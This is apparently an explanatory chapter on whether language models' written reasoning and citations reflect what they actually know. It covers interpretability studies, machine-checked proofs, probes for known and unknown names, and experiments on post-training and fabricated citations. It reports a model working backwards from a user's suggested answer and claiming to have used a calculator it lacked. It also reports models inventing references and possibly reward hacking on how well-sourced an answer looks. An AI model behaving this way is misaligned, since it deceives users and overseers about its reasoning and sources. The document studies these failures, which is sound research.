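The steps a model writes out, however tidy, may not describe how it reached its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They partially traced which internal features influence its output, then suppressed some of those features to see whether the output changed.

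When the problem involved the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched its internal ones, and it did work out the square root of 64. It couldn't directly calculate the cosine of 23,423, but it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. This resembles the reports of code that never ran. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and think the model was guessing, although their method could have missed one.

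In another version of the prompt, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final result was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. Internally, the model worked back from the user's answer, and it gave the cosine as 0.8 because 0.8 × 5 = 4. The correct value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, or 0.92 if it is in degrees.

The researchers then changed the suggested answer to test what the written steps depended on. In the cosine problem, the steps consistently led to whatever number the user had suggested. In the square root problem, the model always calculated the root correctly and reached the right answer. So the same model wrote steps that depended on the hint in the cosine problem and on the mathematics in the square root problem, and a reader couldn't have told which from the text alone.

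Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because they were revealing, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The study therefore can't show how often models work backwards from an answer. People also work backwards, sometimes for good reasons, as when a mathematician guesses a result and then looks for a proof. The cosine argument fails because the only support for the value of 0.8 was the answer it was supposed to establish.

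### Machine-checked proofs

The best evidence that models can produce valid arguments comes from mathematics. Proofs written in prose can be hard to verify. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems in February, notes that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". Several later results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which every step must be explicit. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms or results already proved. It would reject "10 is divisible by 2, so it is divisible by 4", however well the sentence was written.

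In August 2026 OpenAI released its Astra model's Lean proofs of ten results on problems that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that the code contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Lean. In September the company announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), about ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a second model translated it into Lean in another 17.

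On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean long. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified a day later that "both the statement and the proof" were correct. They used several independent checkers so that a bug in one would be unlikely to let an error through.

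unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the Riemann hypothesis was still on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of unsolved problems on 22 November. The institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing isn't a sign of doubt about the logic.

These proofs show that language models can do more than imitate the form of an argument. Steps that merely looked right would almost certainly fail the kernel's checks over thousands of lines, let alone millions. But the proofs don't show how often a model's unchecked reasoning is valid, because a company publishes the proofs that pass, and a checker lets a model discard failed attempts and try again. Alpöge also worked on the problem himself, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

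### What checking adds

The kernel confirms that the proof's steps lead to its final formal statement. It doesn't check whether that statement is the intended one, so a proof of an easier statement with the same name would also pass. The Lean community therefore used two tools to compare Alpöge's statement with the definition of the Riemann Hypothesis already in Mathlib. According to unwire.hk, Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no extra assumption had been added as an axiom.

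A formal proof can pass its check without the accompanying written argument being correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and finds that, for one lemma, the paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, mathematicians who read the paper to understand the solution may be studying an argument that nobody has verified.

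OpenAI also says that its model has solved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. But the company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it, so outsiders can't check the claim.

For most scholarly arguments, a checker could verify only part of the reasoning. To prove formally that the lakes bury more carbon than the peat releases, an author would have to state the areas or an explicit assumption about them. This would expose the missing warrant, which is easy to overlook in the prose version. The checker could then confirm that 41 grams over 10 square kilometres is less than 30 grams over 50, but it could not verify the lakes' area, which someone would still have to measure.

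## Whether models keep track of what they refer to

A program that checks proofs can verify a statement about lakes without any information about real lakes. According to a well-known argument, a language model similarly has no information about the real things it writes about, because it learns only from text.

### The argument from form

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that such a system can't learn what words mean. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) By "form" they mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between a form and what somebody uses it to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. The argument has four steps:

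1. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only forms.
3. Forms alone don't carry enough information for a system to learn that relation.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is true by definition, since Bender and Koller use "language model" only for systems trained purely to predict strings. Their definition fits base models better than current assistants, whose post-training also uses ratings and rewards.

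The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which a thought experiment supports. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It copes with small talk, and when A describes a coconut catapult, it passes for B by replying "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks, the octopus can't help, because it can't connect "bear" or "stick" with anything.

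Bender and Koller put a similar request to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" A current assistant would probably give sensible advice. That weakens the thought experiment, though it doesn't prove that the assistant understands what a bear is. People have written a great deal about bears, and an octopus that had read all of it might give good advice too. Bender and Koller would then have to argue that good advice isn't enough for meaning, which no test of the model's output could settle.

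### Reference through a history of use

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) consider a narrower version of the argument, that models' words don't refer to anything because models have only form and form doesn't determine reference. They think this argument misunderstands how words come to refer.

Their main example is a student called Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano. The sentence wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete, and Luke repeats the claim in a text message. Although his only real belief about Peano is true of Gödel, his message is a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anybody.

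On this view, Luke differs from the ants because he picked up "Peano" from a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. The same goes for ordinary nouns. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but when they call an elm a beech, they say something false, partly because they defer to experts on what "beech" refers to. Philosophers call this position externalism, because it makes reference depend on facts outside the speaker's head.

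A model's training text comes from the same speech community, so its inputs are forms with a history that connects them to people and things, whether or not the model has access to that history. This answers the narrower argument, but Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. Whether they do depends on whether a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense. A speaker may need to intend, at least implicitly, to use a word as others do, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention. They also point out that young children use words to refer without a clear idea of a speech community.

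Bender and Koller's conclusion is about what a model can learn, while Mandelkern and Linzen's is about what its words refer to, so the two papers don't strictly contradict each other. Luke's word, for example, refers to Peano even though Luke has learned almost nothing about him.

### What these views imply for a false reference

The false psychology reference that Naddaf and Quill examined credits three real researchers, Schleider, Abel and Weisz, with an article that doesn't exist. On the historical view, the surnames refer to these researchers because the model learned the names from text about them. The words in the title have their ordinary meanings, but the title doesn't refer to any article, because nobody ever gave an article that title. The whole reference is therefore a false claim about three real people, much like Luke's message about Peano. This seems right, since the researchers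 could reasonably object to the reference.

Common names are harder to match to a particular person. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model trained on text from many communities may often produce words with no definite referent. For example, "Smith, J." in an invented reference might not refer to any particular Smith.

The historical view also clearly implies that the title in a false reference doesn't refer to an article, however often people copy it into their own papers. The title's history of use began with the model's output rather than with an article.

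Bender and Koller's argument implies that a model trained only on form hasn't learned the meaning of the names or the title in a reference, even if the reference is correct.

A third view is that language models produce text without regard to whether it is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for statements made this way. Unlike a liar, who must keep the truth in mind to hide it, a bullshitter only wants to make an impression. Some philosophers think the word fits language models because they are built to produce convincing text. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* objects that this is a category error, since Frankfurt's concept presupposes an agent that can know things. The charge applies to correct references as much as to false ones, because the same process produces both. It also doesn't imply ignorance, since a person can know the truth without caring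 about it.

We can't tell from any of these views whether a model's output tracks the paper it refers to. Luke's message refers to Peano, but he would have sent the same message whoever had proved the theorem. So even if a model's words refer, experiments can still test whether anything inside the model differs between items it knows and items it doesn't, and whether its output depends on that difference.

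### Probes and features

As a model processes a text, it represents each token, at each of its layers, as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b.$$

Researchers choose the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, such as activations from correct and incorrect titles, and then test it on new ones. They often report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen incorrect title higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

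A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information. The model may make no use of it.

A feature, in this field, is a direction in the space of activations that goes with some recognisable property of the text, such as a mention of basketball. Researchers can find features without labels by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the activations $x$ from a few directions out of a large set:

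$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how active the feature is. Most of the $a_j$ are zero for any given token. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most.

In an experiment called steering, researchers add a multiple of one feature's direction to the activations, $x + \alpha d_j$, while the model runs. If the output changes as expected, this is evidence that it depends on the feature, at least at that steering strength.

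### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used both methods on small open models, mainly Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the models for facts about each one. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

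They then scored each feature as the share of known items that activated it minus the share of unknown items that did. A feature active on 90% of known items and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. Some features separated the two groups well for all four types of item, and the best were in the middle layers. One feature was active on "LeBron James", *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

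Steering showed that refusals depend on these features. The researchers asked the assistant version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown items. The model declined almost every time when they strengthened the "unknown" feature, and far less often than normal when they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

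The study also suggests how the features affect recall. In these models, some later attention heads copy facts from the position of a name to the position where the answer begins. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was famous.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Their features still affected the assistant's refusals, so the model probably learns to distinguish known from unknown names during pretraining, and post-training then connects that distinction to refusals. This is good evidence that next-token training produces an internal signal of what the model can recall.

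The signal has less influence on the model's answers to direct questions about what it knows. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an item, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering shifted the answer only a little. The steering was also strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the activations, so the experiments don't show how much the features matter at their normal strength.

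Finally, the researchers looked at questions the model did answer, for signs that it was about to make a mistake. In an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, they found a feature whose activity just before the answer predicted errors with an AUC of 0.73. The feature is also active on phrases such as "his condition was not disclosed". Its predictions are clearly better than guessing, but anyone using them to screen answers would miss many errors or flag many correct answers.

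### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested it with the name Michael Batkin, which the model didn't recognise. When they gave it the start of a sentence about which sport he plays, without the usual assistant format, it continued with "pickleball". In the assistant format, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definite record of him.

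Tracing the features behind the model's apology revealed a group called "can't answer" features. Almost any prompt in the assistant format activates them, so they appear to be on by default. An unfamiliar name activates them further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress them, and the model answers "Basketball".

The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport (in one case chess). When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required changes much larger than the features' normal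 activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

In one of their cases, they asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, the model declined.

Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the "known" features from the Jordan example, and these partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined this question too. Apparently, the name was familiar enough to prevent a refusal even though the model didn't recall a suitable paper.

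The mechanism thus responds to the name, while the question is about the connection between a name and a paper. Batson's case also shows this. The model's refusal was reasonable, but it occurred because the model had little information about him, not because he had written no papers. He co-wrote this study.

This might help explain why, in the large audit by Zhao and colleagues, the real researchers named in invented references tended to be prolific. Models are already more likely to output names that are common in training text. If these names also suppress refusals, a model would be less likely to decline when asked for these researchers' work. Nobody seems to have tested this second explanation.

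### Probes for the fields of a reference

Chen and colleagues looked for such signals in references themselves, using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that did best in their test of output accuracy. They put each generated reference back into the model with labels around the title, authors, venue, year and DOI, and collected the activations for the tokens in each field. Then they trained a separate probe for each field to distinguish correct entries from incorrect ones. No topic appeared in both the training set and the test set, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising a topic.

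In the main comparison, the AUC for each field was between 0.81 and 0.92. Authors were the easiest to classify, and years and venues were the hardest. When a probe trained on one field was tested on another, its AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, which is close to guessing. The model therefore seems to have no single signal that marks a field as false, at least none that these probes found. This may not hold for other models, because probes for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model transferred noticeably better between fields.

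High scores within a field are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. Each probe takes activations from a field the model has already written, so it could rely on properties of the text. For example, if the model often puts the wrong year on recent papers, a probe could do well just by detecting that the year is 2023. This kind of shortcut is quite likely for years, because that probe worked best at the second of 64 layers, where activations still mostly reflect the token itself.

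For comparison, Naser's classifier used only the text of references, and its 88% success rate on pairs is equivalent to an AUC of 0.88. The two results come from different models, labels and references, so we can't subtract one from the other to find how much the activations add. Training a text-only classifier on the same Qwen references would show this.

Chen and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors. For each field, they selected between 30 and 224 neurons, out of almost 1.8 million, whose activity was most reliably associated with mistakes in that field. They switched these neurons off or multiplied their activity by four while the model wrote new references. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

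| Field | Accuracy with no change | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons × 4 | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Suppressing the neurons improved performance on titles and authors, made almost no difference to DOIs and made years and venues worse, although the abstract reports an improvement across fields. Each condition involved only about 100 references, so the 6.5-point gain for titles amounts to six or seven references and could easily be chance.

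The results for random neurons also suggest that accuracy varies a lot for other reasons. Switching off at most 224 random neurons, about one in 8,000, lowered title accuracy by 16 points. Chen and colleagues cite the better results for selected neurons as evidence for their method, but the difference is partly due to how badly the random condition turned out.

They consider the drop after multiplying the neurons by four to be the clearest evidence that these neurons cause errors. But they didn't amplify random neurons for comparison, and amplifying the title neurons also cut author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. The simplest explanation is that the change disrupted the model in general. The study shows that activations contain information about which fields are wrong, but its evidence that a small set of neurons produces the errors is weak.

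### Questioning a model about its own references

Researchers can also test what a model knows about a reference without access to its activations. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) did this by asking the model further questions. They asked directly whether the cited paper exists. They also asked indirectly, by giving only the title and asking who wrote the paper, and repeated this question in several separate conversations.

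When a model is asked several times who wrote a paper, its answers should agree if the paper is real and well known. If the model made up the title, it has no authors to recall and may invent different ones each time. Agrawal and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4, often gave inconsistent authors for invented references and often recalled the right ones for real references. According to the researchers, a model can in that sense be said to know when it is hallucinating a reference.

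This works much like the resampling that researchers use to measure confidence, but it has an advantage for references. The new question leaves out the authors that the model wrote the first time, so the model can't just repeat them. It can also use knowledge that the original question didn't bring out. If someone asked Claude who wrote the ImageNet paper, it would probably name the real authors, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, and the error about Karpathy would be obvious. Claude presumably had this information but didn't use it when the question began with the author.

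The method can misclassify both real and false references. A model may give inconsistent authors for a real but obscure paper because it has learned the title but not who wrote it. It may also give consistent authors for a false reference that many bibliographies have copied.

### Familiarity or truth

These weaknesses make it unclear what the internal signals detect. Most true references are more familiar to a model than most false ones, so a probe for familiarity would also do fairly well as a probe for truth. Distinguishing the two requires testing the probe on true references that are unfamiliar to the model and false ones that are familiar.

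*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides false answers into two kinds. Some draw on information the model has learned about the subject. For example, a model asked where a politician was born might name the city where they made their career. Others are unconnected to any such information. The researchers found that a model produces the first kind through the same internal process as a correct answer, and the activations overlap too much to distinguish. Activations for the second kind form a separate cluster, and these answers are easy to detect. The researchers conclude that activations encode whether a model is recalling learned information, but not whether the answer is true.

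The title overstates this a little, because if a model's activations differ when it has nothing to recall, they carry some information about what it doesn't know. But the distinction fits the examples from Claude well. Pickleball had nothing to do with Michael Batkin, whereas the ImageNet paper came from Karpathy's own field, which makes the second error both harder to detect and more convincing to a reader.

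Other results also point towards familiarity:

| Case | True or real? | Familiar to the model? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs released after the model's training | Yes | No | The "unknown" feature was active more often |
| Papers by Josh Batson | Yes | No | Claude declined to name one |
| The ImageNet paper as Karpathy's work | No | Yes | Claude named it |

Ferrando and colleagues ran the test with songs, using 283 titles. The songs existed, but the models had little chance to learn about them, and the features responded to what the models had learned. The "unknown" feature was also active on "Michael Joordan", although most readers would recognise whom the misspelt name refers to.

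There is some evidence for a signal closer to truth. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which simple probes distinguished true statements from false ones, but also one in which probes trained on one dataset worked poorly on another. A general signal for truth should work across datasets, so this result suggests that each probe had partly learned something specific to its own data.

References would allow a sharper test. Researchers could pair well-known authors with well-known papers, some correctly and some incorrectly, so that every name and title is familiar. A probe that detects only familiarity would do no better than guessing, while one that detects whether these authors wrote this paper would still succeed. But a successful probe might be responding to how often the author and title occur together in the training text. To rule that out, the researchers would need false pairings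 that many people have repeated, such as a misattribution that has spread through bibliographies.

A model that declined to cite unfamiliar titles would avoid many fabrications, because a made-up title usually matches nothing in the training text. It would also withhold some real papers that few people cite. This check would work less well on false references that people have already copied into published papers, because a model trained on those papers may find the titles as familiar as real ones.

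## What training on human and automated ratings adds

A model with an internal signal of what it can recall may still write a reference when that signal is weak, and post-training affects how often this happens. In rating-based post-training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The model learns whatever distinguishes those answers, whether or not the raters meant to reward it.

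Suppose somebody asks for evidence that northern lakes store carbon. One answer cites the nonexistent paper by Harwell and Messina, and another gives no source. If raters prefer an answer with a reference unless they look it up and can't find it, and they look up one reference in ten, the answer with the invented paper would win 90% of these comparisons. An answer with a real paper would win all of them, so training on these ratings would reward finding a real paper only slightly more than making one up.

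In reward hacking, a model does well on the proxy that training measures but worse on the goal that the proxy stands for. Here the proxy is how well sourced an answer looks.

### Marking that favours guessing

Automated marking can encourage guessing even if it checks every answer. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it says "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it averages 64 points and 36 wrong answers.

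Kalai and colleagues point out that abstaining is never the best strategy when a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

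$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the guessing model in the example would score 28 and the one that declines would still score 60. Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties.

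Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers simply right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, and the rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented details. Language models marked answers in four of the ten tests, so a wrong answer could also be marked correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which are trained to predict ratings, and cites work in which model judges often accepted fluent falsehoods.

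The calculation shows what a model would gain by guessing, but it doesn't show that any model has learned to guess. Tests mainly measure finished models, but developers also use the scores to choose between versions, and reinforcement learning can use the same scoring as its reward. Kalai and colleagues compare guessing with the habit of starting too many answers with "Certainly". One extra test can correct that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests, whereas declining to answer loses points on most of them. They also acknowledge that post-training reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions.

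### Requests for citations before and after post-training

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether post-training makes models fabricate more citations. The study was pre-registered, which means that Naboulsi published the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model. It used 900 questions about US federal court cases, academic papers and medical research, with 100 questions of each type in each field:

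| Question type | What the question is about |
|---|---|
| Known-real | A well-cited work that a good model should be able to recall |
| Obscure-but-real | A real work with only 2 to 49 citations, which the model probably can't recall |
| Unanswerable | Something for which no correct citation exists, so any citation is false |

Naboulsi gave the questions to twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. The three series, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 2 13B, each had a base model, a version trained on example answers, a version trained further on pairs of better and worse answers, and a final release.

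Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers:

- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a note that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation
- the question with a request for a detailed answer of at least three paragraphs, with no mention of sources

A program looked up the citations in databases, and a language model with web search checked the doubtful ones. An answer counted as fabricated if any of its citations was false, and an answer without citations counted as clean.

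| Share of answers with a fabricated citation | Question alone | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points overall and by more than 42 points in each of the three fields. Each model's weights stayed the same while the prompt changed, so the request must have caused the rise within the post-trained models.

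Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi used the prompt that asked for a detailed answer as a control. Post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of those answers, 28.4 percentage points less than when the prompt asked for citations. Asking for a longer answer therefore explains only part of the rise.

### Whether base models just cite less

Post-training also made the models cite much more often. The first figure in the table below is the share of all answers with a fabricated citation, and the figure in brackets is the share with any citation.

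| Stage | OLMo 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.3% (5.3%) | 9.4% (21.3%) | 9.0% (18.7%) |
| After example answers | 34.1% (54.9%) | 35.6% (61.5%) | 28.5% (66.6%) |
| After preference pairs | 49.4% (76.1%) | 51.1% (79.8%) | 40.7% (84.1%) |
| Final release | 48.9% (76.3%) | 52.8% (80.3%) | 40.7% (84.2%) |

Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of citing answers that contain a fabrication. From the base model to the final release, this share goes from 62% to 64% for OLMo and stays at 48% for the larger Llama. It rises clearly only for the smaller Llama, from 44% to 66%. So in two of the three series, the base model fabricated less almost entirely because it cited less. The comparison is rough because base and post-trained models may have cited sources for different questions.

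Base models fabricated less when the prompt asked for citations, but according to Naboulsi, this was mostly because they stopped citing. Base models have not been trained on ratings, so they may not have treated the request as an instruction.

Chen and colleagues had the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-30B each fill in a fixed number of references, so neither could choose how much to cite. In lists of 15, the base model got 2.3% of references completely right and the post-trained version 3.1%, and the two were within 2.5 points of each other on every field. Chen and colleagues call the difference negligible. In lists of five, the base model did 4 to 6 points better on authors, years and venues, but the post-trained version did about 6 points better on DOIs.

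These results are compatible with Naboulsi's. Post-training may leave a model's recall of references largely unchanged while making the model cite sources when it recalls none.

However, Chen and colleagues tested only one pair, and a Qwen base model may not be typical. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B. When the prompt asked for citations, that base model's fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much like a post-trained model's. Naboulsi doesn't know why, but the model may have seen instruction data before post-training, as Olmo 3 did.

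With all 15 checkpoints included, the 47.8-point difference shrank to 41.5 points. The rise among post-trained models hardly changed, but the fall among base models almost disappeared. Adjusting for the number of citations also reduced the effect, from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28. Some of the effect therefore arises because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a false one.

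### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi's main prediction was that post-training would increase fabrication most on obscure-but-real questions. These have a correct citation, but the model probably can't recall it, so inventing one is the easiest way to satisfy a rater who doesn't check. If post-training had taught models to exploit such raters, we might expect the largest increase on these questions.

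Fabrication on these obscure questions rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases. (The abstract gives these figures for fabrication "across the board", but they apply only to this type of question.) But the rise was not clearly steeper than for known-real works. With each stage of training, the odds of fabrication grew 9% more on the obscure questions, a difference that could easily be chance. With 15 checkpoints, they grew 7% less.

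The original test had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, because Naboulsi used 12 checkpoints instead of the planned 23. The larger set raised this chance to 83%, so finding no effect with it is stronger evidence against the prediction.

Ratings are also unlikely to be the main cause because most of the rise came after training on example answers, before any training on preference pairs. The preference pairs then added 12 to 15 points, while the share of answers with citations rose by 17 to 21 points. The last stage added almost nothing. Ratings could still have affected the first stage indirectly, since developers often take example answers from models already trained on ratings.

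A simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions, so a model asked for two citations writes two, whether or not it recalls any. Naboulsi acknowledges that the control for length doesn't rule this out. This explanation also fits the early rise, since example answers teach a model to do what the prompt asks. But it doesn't explain why post-trained models fabricated citations in 34% of answers when the prompt contained only the question, unless the examples had taught them that good answers include sources.

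To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training. For example, they could reward one copy of a model for the number of citations it gives and another for the number that refer to real works, then give both the same requests. Naboulsi cites a related experiment by Qi and colleagues, who trained a model on 80 tasks with exploitable scoring and found that its bad behaviour spread well beyond those tasks. The result shows that a flawed reward can produce a general habit, but the experiment didn't involve citations.

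The exact rates are less reliable than the differences. Naboulsi checked 150 citations by hand, without a second checker, and found that about one in five of those the system had called fabricated were not. The original plan had undercounted fabrications because it accepted every citation that the databases had matched, but 8 of 20 in a sample were false. Naboulsi then had 6,852 of the matched citations re-examined. Without this correction, the main difference is 33.5 points instead of 47.8, and the gap between the request for citations and the request for length is 12.6 points instead of 28.4. The judging model also became stricter partway through the study, for unknown reasons, but this apparently did not favour one prompt over another.

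The models were all openly available, had 8 to 72 billion parameters, and could not search, so the results may not apply to current flagship assistants.

### A scorer that looks only at the surface

In another experiment, Naboulsi built a simple model that scores answers on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author and journal names look. After training on Llama answers, the model scored answers from OLMo's final release higher than those from its base model 86% of the time.

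Almost all of this preference came from the number of citations. When Naboulsi kept only pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%. Of those 904 pairs, 856 were ties. By a rough calculation, a rule that picks whichever answer has a citation and picks at random otherwise would choose the final release about 85% of the time.

The experiment therefore shows that a scorer rewarding citations without checking them would favour the model that fabricates more. It doesn't show that real reward models work this way, or that realistic names and journals lead them to reward fabricated citations.

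Naboulsi also looked for signs of fabrication in the activations of the smaller post-trained Llama. A linear probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than guessing on citations, with an AUC of 0.43. A probe trained on citations reached 0.89 on citations from other questions. As with the probes for the fields of a reference, this signal may come partly from how invented citations are worded. Naboulsi had planned to test the 70-billion-parameter version but had the resources to test only a compressed copy of the smaller model.

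### Preferences of users and judges

User votes give some support to the idea that raters reward citations without checking them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who had compared two anonymous search assistants' answers to their own questions. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285, where zero would mean no association.

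Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Answers with many citations may also be longer or more thorough, and users preferred longer answers too. Such answers tend to contain more citations of both kinds, which could make the two coefficients similar even if users paid some attention to relevance.

Researchers seem harder to impress with citations. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, reports that its users clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of its comparisons, in which the raters had access to the sources. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points when its number of citations rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers typically varied. The same increase in the diversity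 of its sources raised the chance by 1.8 points. The first figure holds diversity constant, so many of the extra citations were presumably repeats of the same sources. It therefore doesn't show that researchers would penalise a list of different invented papers.

In *OmniScientist* (2025), other scientific users consistently gave higher ratings to literature reviews with more citations, even when the reviews discussed the sources only briefly. Answers that interpreted a few important works often got lower ratings.

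Hou and colleagues also had four open models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. All four preferred more diverse citations, more strongly than people did, but none significantly preferred a larger number of them. For Skywork-Critic, the only one of the four trained as a reward model, one standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chances of being preferred by 12.8 points. A reward model might simply count citations, as Naboulsi's scorer mostly does, but that would not be typical of these four.

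Experiments that change only a label give clearer evidence of cause. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as written by an expert over the same answers with other labels. It also favoured answers labelled as from 2025 over those labelled as from 1950, by 16 percentage points on one dataset, compared with 4 points for Gemini.

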